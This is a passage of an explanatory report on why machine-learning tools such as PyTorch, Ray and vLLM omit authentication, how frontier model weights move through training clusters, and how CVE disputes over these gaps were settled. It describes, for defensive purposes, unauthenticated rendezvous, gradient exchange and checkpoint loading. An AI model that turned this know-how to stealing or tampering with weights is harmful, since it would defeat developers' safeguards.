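# Machine-learning research tools built for trusted networks, and the protection of frontier model weights

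## What are model weights, and what is a trusted network?

Developers train large AI models on clusters of hundreds or thousands of computers, called nodes, that work together on one job. Much of the software that coordinates these computers carries out instructions from any machine that can reach it, without checking who sent them. It is built for a trusted network, one on which every machine and user is entitled to give the software instructions. Often the most valuable thing on that network is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's limits. Security researchers and the maintainers of these tools disagree about whether the missing checks are a flaw, which matters for protecting frontier models (the most capable of their time) from theft.

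### Model weights

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The finished model consists of a very long list of weights and a fairly short description of how they fit together, called the architecture.

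The file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. Leading American laboratories mostly keep their figures private, so the clearest examples come from developers who publish their weights. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released a model with 379 billion weights, and its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists the file at 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in about four bits (half a byte) each. The programmer Simon Willison put the download at 1.56 terabytes in his blog note *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). At two bytes per weight, it would have been 5.6 terabytes.

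A model still in training takes up more space than the finished file. The K2 Team stored its working copy at four bytes per weight, or about 1.5 terabytes for the largest model, not counting the extra data used by the training algorithm.

The standard argument for guarding weights above everything else comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), and it is that a thief who copies the weights avoids the expense of developing the model. Reproducing a frontier model from scratch takes computing power, training data and unpublished improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system in the hundreds of millions.

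RAND found that the thief would still need only two things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word). That estimate has held up reasonably well. In July 2026 Willison counted seven companies already offering Kimi K3, most of them charging $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, or 0.3 and 1.5 cents per thousand. These retail prices include a profit margin. A thief running a few rented servers would probably be less efficient than a commercial host, but the cost would still be small next to a nine-figure training bill.

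RAND considered a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

A competitor who steals model weights gets a finished product, which *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, describes as something to reuse, adapt or sell at negligible marginal cost. Theft is also a safety risk because the thief may escape the limits that developers place on their models. Some of these limits, such as filters and usage monitoring, are in software around the model, which the thief does not run. Others are trained into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary could remove these too and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

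A developer also cannot recall a copy of the weights once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

This argument is limited because stolen weights lose value over time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights), describes such models catching up with closed ones within a few months. RAND itself sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. Nobody has any reason to steal Kimi K3, for example, because its weights are public. A lead of a few months could still be worth a great deal to a rival company or a government. The argument from misuse weakens over the same few months, but only if the public models are equally capable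 in the dangerous areas.

### A research cluster

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail two Meta clusters where model weights are produced, one with 16,000 GPUs and one with 8,000. The clusters are made up of servers, called nodes, with eight GPUs each. To run code, a researcher writes a short script and submits it as a job to the scheduler, a program that finds free nodes and starts the code on all of them at once. Researchers submitted about 7,200 jobs a day on the larger cluster and 4,400 on the smaller. Most jobs were small. Those using 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the total but used 12% of the computing time.

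All the nodes use shared storage, which holds researchers' home directories, software, training data and results. Kokolis and colleagues say they favoured simplicity and ease of use because a research cluster has to handle work that nobody can foresee. The K2 Team's newer cluster is set up in much the same way, with eight-GPU nodes and the same scheduler, and it ran other workloads alongside the team's own.

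Large jobs fail often, because a fault in one node can stop thousands of GPUs. Training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the job can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. Its largest model trained for 450,000 steps in the main phase, which implies about 1,800 checkpoints, plus those from steps the team repeated after rewinding the run, which it did 40 times. The team deleted most of the old checkpoints, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps, and copied completed ones to Amazon's cloud storage. So during training, a model's weights exist as a changing set of copies in more than one place, and quite a few programs need to read and write them.

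Model weights also move between GPUs during training. The K2 Team's largest model was too big for any single GPU, so the training software split it across many and had them send each other the missing pieces, one layer at a time, as the calculation required. Much of the traffic inside the cluster therefore consists of weights. The links are fast enough that one node could in principle send all 758 gigabytes in about two seconds, so the model's size is hardly an obstacle to moving it within the cluster. RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent, which is plausible for the slower connections leading out of a data centre.

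The code changes constantly as well. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes stopping a training run by hand to change its code as normal. Engineers at ByteDance, a Chinese company, did this so often that they built a way to load new code onto the same machines without setting them up again. Urgent fixes stop the training immediately, while less urgent changes wait for the next breakdown or for a deadline, such as 24 hours. A security rule that blocked unfamiliar code would block much of this routine work.

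### Checking who is asking

In computer security, authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes whether that person or program is allowed to do what is requested. For example, an employee may be able to log in under their own name but not be authorized to open the payroll files.

Encryption in transit adds further protection by scrambling data as it crosses a network, so a machine that intercepts the traffic cannot read it. On a training cluster, that traffic includes the model weights.

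These protections exist partly to prevent remote code execution, which means making another computer run code of one's choosing over a network. On an ordinary web server, this is close to the worst thing that can happen, because the attacker gains whatever access the server's own program had. On a research cluster, the problem is only unauthorized code, since the cluster exists to run code that people send over the network, and does so several thousand times a day. A researcher's job and an intruder's job can look identical except for whether the sender was entitled to submit it. Software that performs neither authentication nor authorization cannot check this.

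The older approach to securing a network is to defend its edge. A firewall, which filters traffic between the internal network and the internet, keeps outsiders out, while anyone inside can reach a broad range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport. Passengers go through security once and can then move around the boarding area with staff and aircrew, all of them trusted because they passed the same checkpoint. The weakness is that an attacker who gets through once can move from system to system with little to stop them, which security specialists call lateral movement.

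The alternative is zero trust, in which the defender assumes that an attacker is already inside and gives a request no extra trust for coming from the internal network. In the airport, this would mean a guard at every door who checks each person's identity and whether that person may go through that door. Rose and colleagues want the area of automatic trust to be as small as possible, with every connection authenticated and all traffic encrypted.

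They also concede that most organisations will run a mixture of the two approaches for some time. NIST and 24 collaborators have already built 19 example systems based on the idea, using commercially available technology. But these are designed for enterprise networks, where a short delay at login matters little. The idea is harder to apply to a training cluster, where thousands of chips wait on one another.

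For machine-learning tools, a trusted network is one that people and machines can join only after a security check. The tools run inside the network and rely on someone else to have done that check properly.

### CVEs and severity scores

When somebody finds a weakness in software, it usually receives an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The entry and its identifying number are both called a CVE. The catalogue lets people discussing a flaw be sure they mean the same one. A CVE Program board oversees the catalogue, and the MITRE Corporation, an American nonprofit, administers it.

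Most of the numbers come from a network of approved organisations, the CVE Numbering Authorities, rather than from either of them. According to the program's current rulebook, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), many of these organisations are suppliers cataloguing flaws in their own products. The supplier often gets the first chance to decide whether a reported problem is a vulnerability. Others can contest the decision, so some entries are labelled "disputed".

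The rulebook's definition of a vulnerability covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This works well when a program is supposed to keep strangers out and fails. It is much less clear how the definition applies when a program is meant, according to its manual, only for trusted networks, but someone runs it on an untrusted one and it carries out a stranger's instructions.

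Many CVEs also come with a score out of 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the bands for the current version: 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. People usually quote the base score, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw (over the internet or only at the machine's own keyboard, with or without a password) and how much damage would follow.

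FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, stresses in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk, and should not be used alone to judge risk. Separate metrics cover whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how a particular organisation has set up its systems.

This distinction matters for tools built on the assumption of a trusted network. A program that runs anyone's code without requiring a password will almost inevitably get a base score near the top of the scale. The score is the same whether the program is open to the whole internet or sits on an isolated network that six people can use, although the danger is far greater in the first case. If the tools don't check who is using them, their security depends on whether AI developers can keep the group of people who can reach them as small as the tools' designers assumed.

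## Why do machine-learning frameworks leave out authentication?

Machine-learning frameworks leave out authentication deliberately. The maintainers of the main tools openly document its absence, and PyTorch's maintainers give speed as the reason. Although speed is a good reason to leave messages unencrypted, it is a weak reason not to check who is connecting. The lack of authentication probably has more to do with the tools' origins and the view that someone else is responsible for securing the network.

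### PyTorch

PyTorch is a free library for building and training neural networks. To train on many GPUs, a developer starts many copies of the same program, called processes, usually one for each GPU. PyTorch's distributed package connects these processes.

The core of the package is a library called c10d. PyTorch's manual, *Distributed communication package*, describes how c10d groups processes and gives them shared operations. In a broadcast, one process sends its data to all the others. In an all-reduce, the processes add up their numbers and each receives the total. A lower-level library sends the data, usually Nvidia's NCCL for GPUs or Gloo for CPUs.

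TCPStore is a small table of names and values that one process hosts and others read and write over the network. RPC (remote procedure call) lets a process run a function on another machine and get the result back.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as supplied with version 2.6, says that "for performance reasons" its distributed-computing features have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it, so anyone who can reach the network can run code with the same privileges as the person using PyTorch. The maintainers intend these features for internal communication only.

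The design predates the warning. PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues*, the policy supplied with version 1.13.1, was a seven-line file on how to report a flaw and did not mention the distributed package.

### Ray

Ray runs computing jobs on a cluster, finding machines for each job, dividing up the work and handling failures. Its *Security* page describes it as an easy way to run arbitrary code on one or more nodes. Developers can submit jobs through a web dashboard, a job-submission service or a client program on their own computer, and each of these gives complete access to the cluster.

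Ray is built to run whatever code users submit, so it doesn't treat any code as forbidden. Its developers write that Ray does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is hidden software that gives an intruder lasting control of a machine, and an S3 bucket is a folder in Amazon's cloud storage.) Ray also does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other or control what different developers may do there. Teams that need separation are supposed to run separate clusters.

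According to the page, developers must submit only code they trust, and whoever provides the machines must put them on an isolated network. Since version 2.52.0, users have been able to require a token, a kind of password, but the framework's developers present this as an extra layer of protection on top of the isolated network.

### vLLM

vLLM runs finished language models and answers users' requests. A large model may not fit on one machine, so vLLM can divide it among several. Some GPUs may share the work of a single layer, while others hold different layers or whole copies of the model. All these arrangements produce constant traffic between nodes. The nodes also pass each other the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text that the model has already processed, so that it need not start again for each new word.

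vLLM's *Security* guide for version 0.26 calls all traffic between nodes "insecure by default" and tells users to put the nodes on an isolated network. Part of the reason is that vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed package, even on a single machine, and that package does not check who is connecting. By default, PyTorch's TCPStore listens on all of a machine's network interfaces, so a server connected to both a private cluster network and an office network would accept connections from either.

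vLLM does have authentication for the outside world. An operator can require a key from customers who send requests, although the guide warns that the key covers only some of the server's functions. The traffic between nodes has no equivalent, because its developers expect only other nodes to send it.

### One training job, from launch to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to train a small language model on two nodes with eight GPUs each. Each GPU can hold a full copy of the model, so all 16 can work on different parts of the data at once.

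The researcher submits a script, and the scheduler starts 16 copies of it, one per GPU. Each process reads four settings: the network address of the first node, a port number on that node, the number of processes in the job, and its rank, a number from 0 to 15. PyTorch accepts all four without checking them, so a process whose settings give it rank 5 keeps that rank for the whole job.

The processes then have to find one another, a step PyTorch's developers call rendezvous. Process 0 opens a TCPStore at the address in the settings, and the other 15 connect to it. The store's own settings include a host name, a port, an expected number of users and a timeout of five minutes, but no password or key. The store can check that enough processes have connected, but not that they are the right ones. Each process gets the details it needs to reach the others from the store, and accepts them without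 any proof of who wrote them. The researcher could instead have used a file on shared storage as the meeting point and relied on the storage system to keep other people out.

Next, the processes connect directly to one another. They don't check that whatever answers at the address listed for rank 5 is really rank 5. Process 0 sends its starting weights to the other 15, which overwrite their own copies with whatever they receive.

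Training now repeats the same few operations many thousands of times. Each GPU runs its copy of the model on its own share of the data and computes gradients, the adjustments to the weights that would reduce the model's errors. The GPUs then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, usually by forming a ring. Each GPU sends a portion of its numbers to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes on the result, until every portion has a complete total somewhere in the ring. The totals then travel round the ring until every GPU has all of them. With 16 GPUs, this takes 30 rounds of passing. In each round, a GPU accepts the numbers without checking that they came from its neighbour or that nobody altered them on the way. All 16 copies of the model end up with identical weights, so a wrong number from one GPU affects every copy.

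PyTorch does check for breakdowns during this stage. For example, if an operation between GPUs takes more than ten minutes, PyTorch by default abandons it and stops the process. Breakdowns like this are the usual problem on a working cluster, and nearly all the safeguards in PyTorch's distributed package are meant to handle them.

Process 0 periodically saves a checkpoint to shared storage. If a node fails, the scheduler restarts the job, and 16 new processes load the checkpoint without checking that the earlier run wrote it or that nobody has changed it since. When training ends, the processes close their connections, the scheduler frees the nodes, and the last checkpoint stays on shared storage for another job to load.

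The scheduler normally records which researcher submitted a job. The job's processes then connect to one another without using that information and without having to prove that they belong to the same job.

### Does checking slow training down?

PyTorch's policy gives one reason for omitting both authorization and encryption. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a popular library for models built from decision trees, also gives one reason for two omissions, saying that the developers decided against TLS authentication or encryption between machines "for performance reasons". TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary websites, checks identity when a connection opens and encrypts everything afterwards. Because it normally provides both together, developers may come to think of them as causing a single slowdown.

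Encryption adds much more overhead than authentication, because a process has to encrypt every message for as long as training lasts but needs to check identity only when a connection opens.

Encrypting all communication can make training many times slower. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured training in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's work even from the company that owns the machines. Only the processor and GPU packages count as trusted, so every message that leaves one has to be encrypted and carry a code that reveals tampering. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average across their tests, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.

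Much of the slowdown comes from the way GPUs pass data around a ring. In every round, the sender encrypts the data and the receiver decrypts and verifies it. Four GPUs need six rounds for each all-reduce, and the number grows linearly with the size of the ring. PyTorch also sends gradients in many small batches so that the GPUs can keep calculating during the transfers, which normally saves time but here multiplies the encryption work. When Lee and colleagues made the batches larger, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Developers would still not accept a threefold slowdown in a training run that already takes months.

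This is an extreme case, though, because the encryption covers the links between GPUs inside a single machine, which an outsider on the network cannot tap. Encrypting only the traffic between machines is closer to what PyTorch leaves out. Naser, Sadeghi Lahijani and colleagues (2020) measured something similar on a scientific computing cluster in *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications*. They added encryption to MPI, the standard message-passing system for supercomputers, and ran it over 10-gigabit Ethernet and 40-gigabit InfiniBand networks.

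| Test, with the fastest encryption library they report | Extra time on Ethernet | Extra time on InfiniBand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two processes exchanging 256-byte messages | 5.9% | 80.9% |
| Two processes exchanging 2-megabyte messages | 78.3% | 215.2% |
| Whole scientific programs, on eight nodes | 12.75% | 17.93% |

The complete programs slowed down much less because they spend most of their time calculating. An 18% slowdown would still matter to an AI developer, since it would keep a very expensive cluster busy for about 18% longer.

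Encryption overhead could easily be higher on a modern training cluster. In all of these tests, encryption added more overhead on the faster network, because the processors could not encrypt data as quickly as the network could carry it. The cluster that trained K2-Horizon can move about 3,000 gigabits a second out of each node, roughly 75 times the speed of Naser and colleagues' InfiniBand network. Newer processors encrypt faster too, but probably not 75 times faster. Training clusters also let network cards read GPU memory directly, which would not be possible if software encrypted messages on the main processor.

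Neither group measured how much time a job would lose by checking identity once, when each connection opens, but a rough calculation suggests it would be small. Suppose a job uses 4,000 GPUs, every process connects to every other, and each check takes a millisecond. Each process would then spend about four seconds on checks at the start of the job. A hundred restarts would add less than seven minutes to a run lasting weeks or months. Even if each check took ten times as long, those restarts would add little more than an hour.

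PyTorch's developers have good reason to limit checks that are repeated throughout training. One version of the all-reduce operation does not check that every node has supplied data of the same shape. According to the manual, this makes the operation significantly faster, but a mismatch will produce wrong answers without any error message. A check at connection time is not repeated in this way, so speed is hardly a reason to leave it out.

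A one-time check would turn away a stranger who tries to connect, but unlike encryption, it wouldn't stop someone who can intercept the traffic from reading or altering the weights. Speed therefore explains why frameworks leave traffic open to interception, but not why they let strangers connect.

### Ease of use

Convenience may be another reason. Meta designed its research clusters for simplicity, and ByteDance's engineers change their code constantly. A forgotten password or an expired certificate can waste an afternoon and leave hundreds of GPUs idle.

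Distributing secrets is also awkward. Even Naser and colleagues, whose subject was secure communication, left key distribution for future work and wrote the encryption key into their prototype's source code.

But in the two-node job, the scheduler already gives each process four settings. It could generate a random password for each job and pass it as a fifth setting, and the researcher would never have to see it. Convenience is a better reason for leaving authentication out of Ray, since people connect to a Ray cluster from their own computers and would have to manage the password themselves.

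Even Ray had an authentication option early on. An old version of its *Security* page describes a password, switched off by default, for Redis, the database that Ray then used to coordinate its work. The developers offered it for clusters that were exposed to the internet and couldn't use a firewall, but said the best fix was still a secure, trusted network.

Authorization is harder than authentication for a tool like Ray. A password can keep out strangers, but to limit what a permitted user's code does once it is running, Ray would have to separate users inside the cluster, which would require a substantial redesign.

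### Inheritance from scientific computing

PyTorch's distributed package borrows heavily from MPI. Its processes have ranks, belong to a group called the world, and perform broadcasts, all-gathers and all-to-alls, all of which are MPI terms. PyTorch can still use MPI itself, among other systems, to send data. Ray and vLLM both began as research projects at the University of California, Berkeley.

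On a traditional supercomputer, scientists log in at a guarded entry point, and their programs then run on a private network behind it. There was little demand for further protection. Naser and colleagues reviewed the earlier attempts to encrypt MPI and found serious flaws in all of them. One used an encryption method long known to be insecure, and none could reliably detect tampering. Naser and colleagues say nobody had pointed this out in the research literature before, which suggests that few people were relying on these systems. They took up the subject because scientists were moving their work to public clouds, which lack that private network.

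This history explains why the frameworks leave out authentication better than it justifies the omission. An intruder on a university supercomputer would mostly have found unfinished simulations of little use to anyone else, but a training cluster running software designed the same way may hold weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

### The network as the operator's job

Ray's developers state this view most directly, writing that security and isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". A reasonable argument for it is that a cluster runs dozens of programs, and one well-guarded boundary protects them all, including the old and badly written ones. If every tool had its own password system, an operator would have to configure each one correctly, and an intruder would need to find only one mistake. The operator also knows who should be on the network, which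 a library's developers cannot know.

PyTorch's developers have added authentication where they expected strangers to connect. TorchServe, a PyTorch tool for offering models to users over a network, requires a token by default, although its developers no longer maintain it. This fits the idea that PyTorch's distributed package has no authentication checks because its developers expect only colleagues to connect.

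The view works only if operators know about the job and can do it, and a case involving vLLM suggests that this is a lot to expect. *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how vLLM's developers let operators choose a private network address for KV cache transfers, intending to keep the service off other networks. PyTorch's TCPStore listened on every network regardless of the address chosen. If the developers of a major project can misjudge how PyTorch behaves, an ordinary operator who follows their instructions has little chance of noticing the mistake.

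Responsibility for network security can also pass from one group to the next. PyTorch's maintainers leave it to whoever uses PyTorch, and vLLM's maintainers leave it to whoever runs vLLM. When a researcher reported another flaw in vLLM's traffic between nodes, the maintainers decided not to fix it. According to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, the flaw affected only an old part of the program that was already off by default, and a fix would have required extensive changes. The maintainers told anyone still using that part to secure the network instead. The software company Red Hat says in *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) that its own products restrict vLLM to an isolated network by default. People who install vLLM themselves have to set up that isolation.

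Treating a protection as the operator's job also affects whether its absence counts as a flaw. For instance, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) covers a PyTorch CVE that several parties dispute because they consider the behaviour intended.

### Trust in files

Programs have to serialize their data, or turn it into bytes, before sending it over a network or saving it to disk. Python, the language of most machine-learning work, comes with a serialization format called pickle that can store almost any object. It does this partly by storing instructions for rebuilding the object. The computer follows those instructions when it opens the file, so opening a pickle file can run code.

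PyTorch and XGBoost both use pickle to pass some objects between machines, and Ray uses a close variant. PyTorch's manual warns beside each relevant function that pickle is insecure and that users should accept only data they trust. Like the advice about networks, this leaves the decision to the user. vLLM likewise assumes that its cache folders are private, so it loads files from them without checking whether anyone has altered them, even when loading them can run code.

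PyTorch's policy states that "Pytorch models are programs" and tells users never to open an untrusted checkpoint in the ordinary way. It recommends using either safetensors, a format the maintainers consider the safest but also the most limited, or a restricted loading mode called "weights only", which the policy describes as secure "to our knowledge". In January 2026, the OSV entry *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) recorded a flaw in that mode that might let a malicious checkpoint run code. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.10.

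Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined how well such protections work in five frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs for sharing models (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). Most either did little about malicious files or left the problem to the user.

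The researchers looked most closely at the "safe mode" in Keras and at Skops, a library for scikit-learn. Both were presented as secure ways to keep the convenience of storing a whole model, code included, in one file. Both avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a plain text format that many people regard as harmless. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, that could let a model file run an attacker's code. The JSON itself was harmless, but Keras and Skops used it to decide which code to load and run, and did not check those choices strictly enough. The maintainers have since fixed all six flaws.

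Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented scanning for dangerous files. Several weeks after details of the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an example of each with the company's permission. Hugging Face labelled three unsafe and two safe, and never finished checking the sixth. It also marked some harmless models as unsafe.

The researchers then surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They showed those 53 respondents short pieces of code for loading a shared model and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel running each one.

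| Way of loading the model | Average comfort | People worried about hidden code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, ordinary loading | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The word "safe" seems to have reassured people. Eight still worried about Keras's safe mode, and half of them were cybersecurity specialists. The PyTorch result may be more worrying, because ordinary loading puts no limits on pickle, yet 25 of these 53 experienced people did not mention hidden code as a concern. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub with scanners. Digregorio and colleagues recruited people through social media and direct contacts, and they describe the results as indicative only. Still, the differences between the settings were unlikely to be due to chance.

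Google's security team first responded to a report of one of the Keras flaws by declining to treat safe mode as a real security barrier, saying that "models are code". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw. Many users will not have received the fix, since versions of Keras from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

The study is about models from strangers, while most checkpoints on a training cluster come from the developer's own earlier jobs. Those files are only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can write to the shared storage. Digregorio and colleagues did not test safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and should remove most of the danger from the file itself. But the developer still needs code that describes the model's architecture, and has to trust the source of that code.

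## Is a missing authentication check a vulnerability?

A tool's documentation has usually determined whether the CVE catalogue lists a missing authentication check as a flaw. Maintainers have generally managed to get an entry marked as disputed or withdrawn when the documentation openly states that the check is missing. They have accepted and fixed flaws that let in people the tool was documented to keep out. The CVE rulings are not fully consistent, and many security researchers think this approach lets suppliers excuse a dangerous design by documenting it.

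### Bishop Fox's report on Ray

On 28 August 2023, the security-testing firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported three flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. The main flaw was that Ray's dashboard and client program did not check who was sending them jobs. Anyone who could reach either could run code on every node and read whatever the cluster stored. On a typical installation in Amazon's cloud, an intruder could also try to obtain Ray's credentials, which by default give full control over the owner's rented machines and stored files.

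Ray's documentation described an optional mode in which machines prove their identity with certificates. Bishop Fox saw no way, even with this mode on, to give people different permissions, such as letting someone view the dashboard but not submit jobs.

The other two flaws let a stranger read files from the server or relay web requests through it. Protect AI, which runs huntr, a platform for reporting flaws in AI software, had already received reports of both. The researcher Bryce Bearchell also reported the missing authentication through huntr, at about the same time as Bishop Fox. Those reports were not pursued because Anyscale maintained that Ray behaved this way by design.

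By the end of November, five Ray flaws had CVE numbers. Anyscale announced in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of them, though it preferred to call even these "bugs" rather than "vulnerabilities". One of the four allowed a malformed request to the dashboard to run code, but this gave an attacker no new power, because anyone able to send that request could already have asked the dashboard to run the same code.

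Anyscale declined to fix the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which covers the missing authentication. It argued that this was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug", because Ray exists to run whatever code people send it and its security boundary lies outside the cluster. The company had seriously considered adding authentication but decided against it, fearing that users would trust it too much and end up with "the facade of security" instead of a properly isolated cluster.

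Anyscale also conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as a second layer of defence. Two years later, in November 2025, version 2.52.0 added token authentication but left it off by default.

The two companies gave users much the same advice. Bishop Fox recommended running Ray on an isolated network and putting a login page in front of the dashboard if people needed to reach it from outside. The companies disagreed about whether Ray was defective when users ignored that advice.

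### The "disputed" label

The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is tagged "disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation says the software is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. The CVE Program requires an explanation with every such tag, and its members must include both the tag and the explanation when they display an entry.

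The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds its own assessments to many entries, gave this one a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Like any base score, it does not account for whether a particular cluster is isolated.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a dispute starts with the organisation that issued the CVE number and can go up through several levels to a council of the program's senior members. If the objection is valid but the issuer will not change the entry, the entry is tagged as disputed and can stay that way indefinitely. In the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, some participants suggested that a group with varied perspectives should make a final decision in such cases, while others thought readers were better served by seeing both sides.

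Few CVE entries are disputed. *All American CVE Rejects*, an analysis by the network-security company runZero, counted 126 disputed entries among 31,103 from 2023, or about 0.4%. Disputed entries are not usually removed, and only 17 from that year went from disputed to rejected.

### The argument over Ray's tokens

The argument resumed when Ray added token authentication but left it off by default. On 26 November 2025, the security firm VulnCheck assigned this default a separate CVE number, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scored it at 9.3 and mentioned that Anyscale planned to turn tokens on by default in a later release.

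VulnCheck withdrew the number six days later at the request of MITRE, which oversees part of the program's hierarchy. The reason given in NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) is that the entry "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34351 (GCVE-0-2025-34351)* (2025) shows that by 9 December the record also cited a conflict with CVE-2023-48022 and listed that older number as the replacement.

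On 17 December, MITRE updated the older entry but kept its "disputed" tag. It added a statement to the note that customers using version 2.52.0 or later can choose token authentication "within that environment", meaning the controlled network.

The two reasons for withdrawing VulnCheck's CVE number are somewhat inconsistent. If Anyscale's security model determines what counts as a flaw, CVE-2023-48022 should be withdrawn too, since it describes the same behaviour. If the only problem was duplication, the behaviour might still be a vulnerability. MITRE has effectively accepted Anyscale's argument against the new entry while leaving the old one in place.

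The same behaviour has a third CVE number, which the software company GitLab marks as a withdrawn duplicate in *CVE-2024-57000* (2025). NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) classifies the missing authentication as server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an outsider relay requests through a server. That classification fits a different Ray flaw. Bishop Fox swapped the two flaws' CVE numbers when it first published its report, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Found in Ray AI Framework* repeated the mistake before correcting it. That mix-up probably led to the wrong classification.

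### The PyTorch cases

PyTorch's distributed package has led to similar disputes. CVE-2024-5480 concerned the package's RPC feature, which lets a process run a function on another machine. The complaint was that the receiving machine did not restrict which functions the sender could request. The issuer has reportedly since rejected the entry.

CVE-2024-48063 concerned RemoteModule, which uses RPC to place part of a model on another machine. The complaint was that the receiving machine unpacks serialized data without checking it, and unpacking can run code. The entry is still in the catalogue, but several parties dispute it because they consider the behaviour intended.

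GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, keeps a database of security advisories. It withdrew one about PyTorch's distributed features on the grounds that the advisory described known functionality.

GitHub has treated Ray more strictly. It still gives a critical rating to its advisory on the missing authentication, which OSV republishes as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023). It gives the same rating to its advisory on the token setting, OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), which it still listed as live two months after VulnCheck withdrew the matching CVE. PyTorch and Ray both run code for anyone who can reach them, as their developers say. It is hard to see a difference in design that would justify the different treatment.

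### The vLLM case

CVE-2025-47277 is a vulnerability in vLLM. PyTorch's TCPStore, which vLLM used for KV cache transfers, listened on every network interface even when the operator had chosen a private address. vLLM's maintainers treated this as a flaw in their own software and changed vLLM so that TCPStore would listen only on the chosen address. PyTorch's maintainers considered TCPStore's original behaviour intentional.

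The CVE Program's rules help explain this apparent contradiction. If one product's feature can be used securely, each other product that becomes vulnerable by using it insecurely gets its own CVE. vLLM's fix showed that secure use was possible, so the rules support an entry for vLLM.

Nobody seriously disputed that entry, although vLLM lacked authentication both before and after the fix. The maintainers had promised operators a private service, but the service was more public than that.

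### The maintainers' case

The maintainers' central argument is that a vulnerability has to give an attacker something the software was supposed to withhold, and that Ray withholds nothing from people who can reach it. Someone who runs a job on a Ray cluster is using the product correctly, whatever the job does. If running code on request were a flaw, the only complete fix would be to remove the feature that people install Ray for.

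They can also point out that the limit is clearly documented. An operator who connects a Ray cluster to the public internet has broken an explicit condition of use, and Anyscale can't prevent this remotely.

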